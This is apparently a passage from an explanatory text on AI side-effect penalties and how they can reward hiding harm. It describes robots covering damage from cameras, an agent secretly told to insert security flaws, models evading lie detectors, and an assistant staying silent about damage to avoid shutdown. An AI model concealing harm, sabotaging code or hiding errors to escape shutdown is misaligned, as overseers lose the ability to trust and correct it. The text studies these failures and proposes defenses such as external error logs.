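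A hedonist would object to both measures. They penalise breaking a vase that everyone disliked, and may ignore an hour of pain that leaves no lasting mark, because the system can still reach every state afterwards. Amodei and colleagues accept part of this objection. They regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and see no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Lindner and colleagues add that a penalty would discourage a plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

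The measures also favour the way things already are. That is reasonable for an assistant moving files, but less so when people are badly off, because the penalty protects the arrangements that keep them that way. Weights learned from human ratings could correct for this, but raters would probably give little weight to a loss they had never noticed, so the original problem would return.

### When a penalty rewards hiding

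A penalty computed from the true state gives the robot no reason to hide a broken vase, because covering the vase with a cloth doesn't mend it. Hiding it may even increase the penalty, since the cloth is another change. If the designer computes the penalty from a camera image instead, covering the vase removes the penalty, so the penalty creates a reason to hide damage.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker models acting as overseers. An action loses more points the further the overseers' scores for it are from their scores for a cautious default, and the penalty grows after each harmful choice that comes to light. They tested this on a programming agent that they had secretly told, half the time, to add security flaws to its most thorough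 solution. With a target of 5%, the method cut the rate of accepting flawed code from 55% to 5.0%, but it also cut the share of problems solved from 29% to 14%. The method is useful against harms that somebody eventually discovers, but a flaw that no overseer notices and nobody finds later adds nothing to the penalty, so an agent trained against that penalty could gain by hiding flaws better.

The designer could also base the penalty on the system's own predictions of what it will change. The penalty can then cover effects that the overseer can't see, but if training can alter the predictions, the system may get more reward by learning to underestimate its effects. Models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments learned to evade lie detectors under similar pressure. In the *SafeLife* experiments, Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by first training the network that estimated the auxiliary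 goal and then keeping it fixed.

Even a penalty based on the true state depends on how the designer describes that state. If the description includes every file date and temporary file, almost any action counts as a large change, and the system may do best by doing nothing. A coarser description avoids this but can miss real damage. If the designer describes a photo archive only by its number of files and their thumbnails, the archive looks intact even after the assistant has ruined the full-size photos and kept the thumbnails.

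A less obvious problem with the attainable utility formula is that it can penalise telling someone about a harm, since telling them is itself an action with effects. Suppose an assistant has damaged an archive, and the owner will switch the assistant off if she finds out. If it does nothing, it stays silent and keeps running. If it tells her, she shuts it down and it can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, so a stepwise penalty that counts later effects is highest for honesty. Turner and colleagues designed the measure so that a system would accept being switched off but not try to switch itself off, and a confession that predictably ends in shutdown resembles a system switching itself off.

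The designer can fix this by choosing a different default, much as Krakovna and colleagues suggest for the car that follows the road. If the default is to write a complete error log, the assistant isn't penalised for reporting the damage, and any penalty is for leaving it out. A program outside the assistant's control could also write the log, so that failures are recorded whatever the assistant does.
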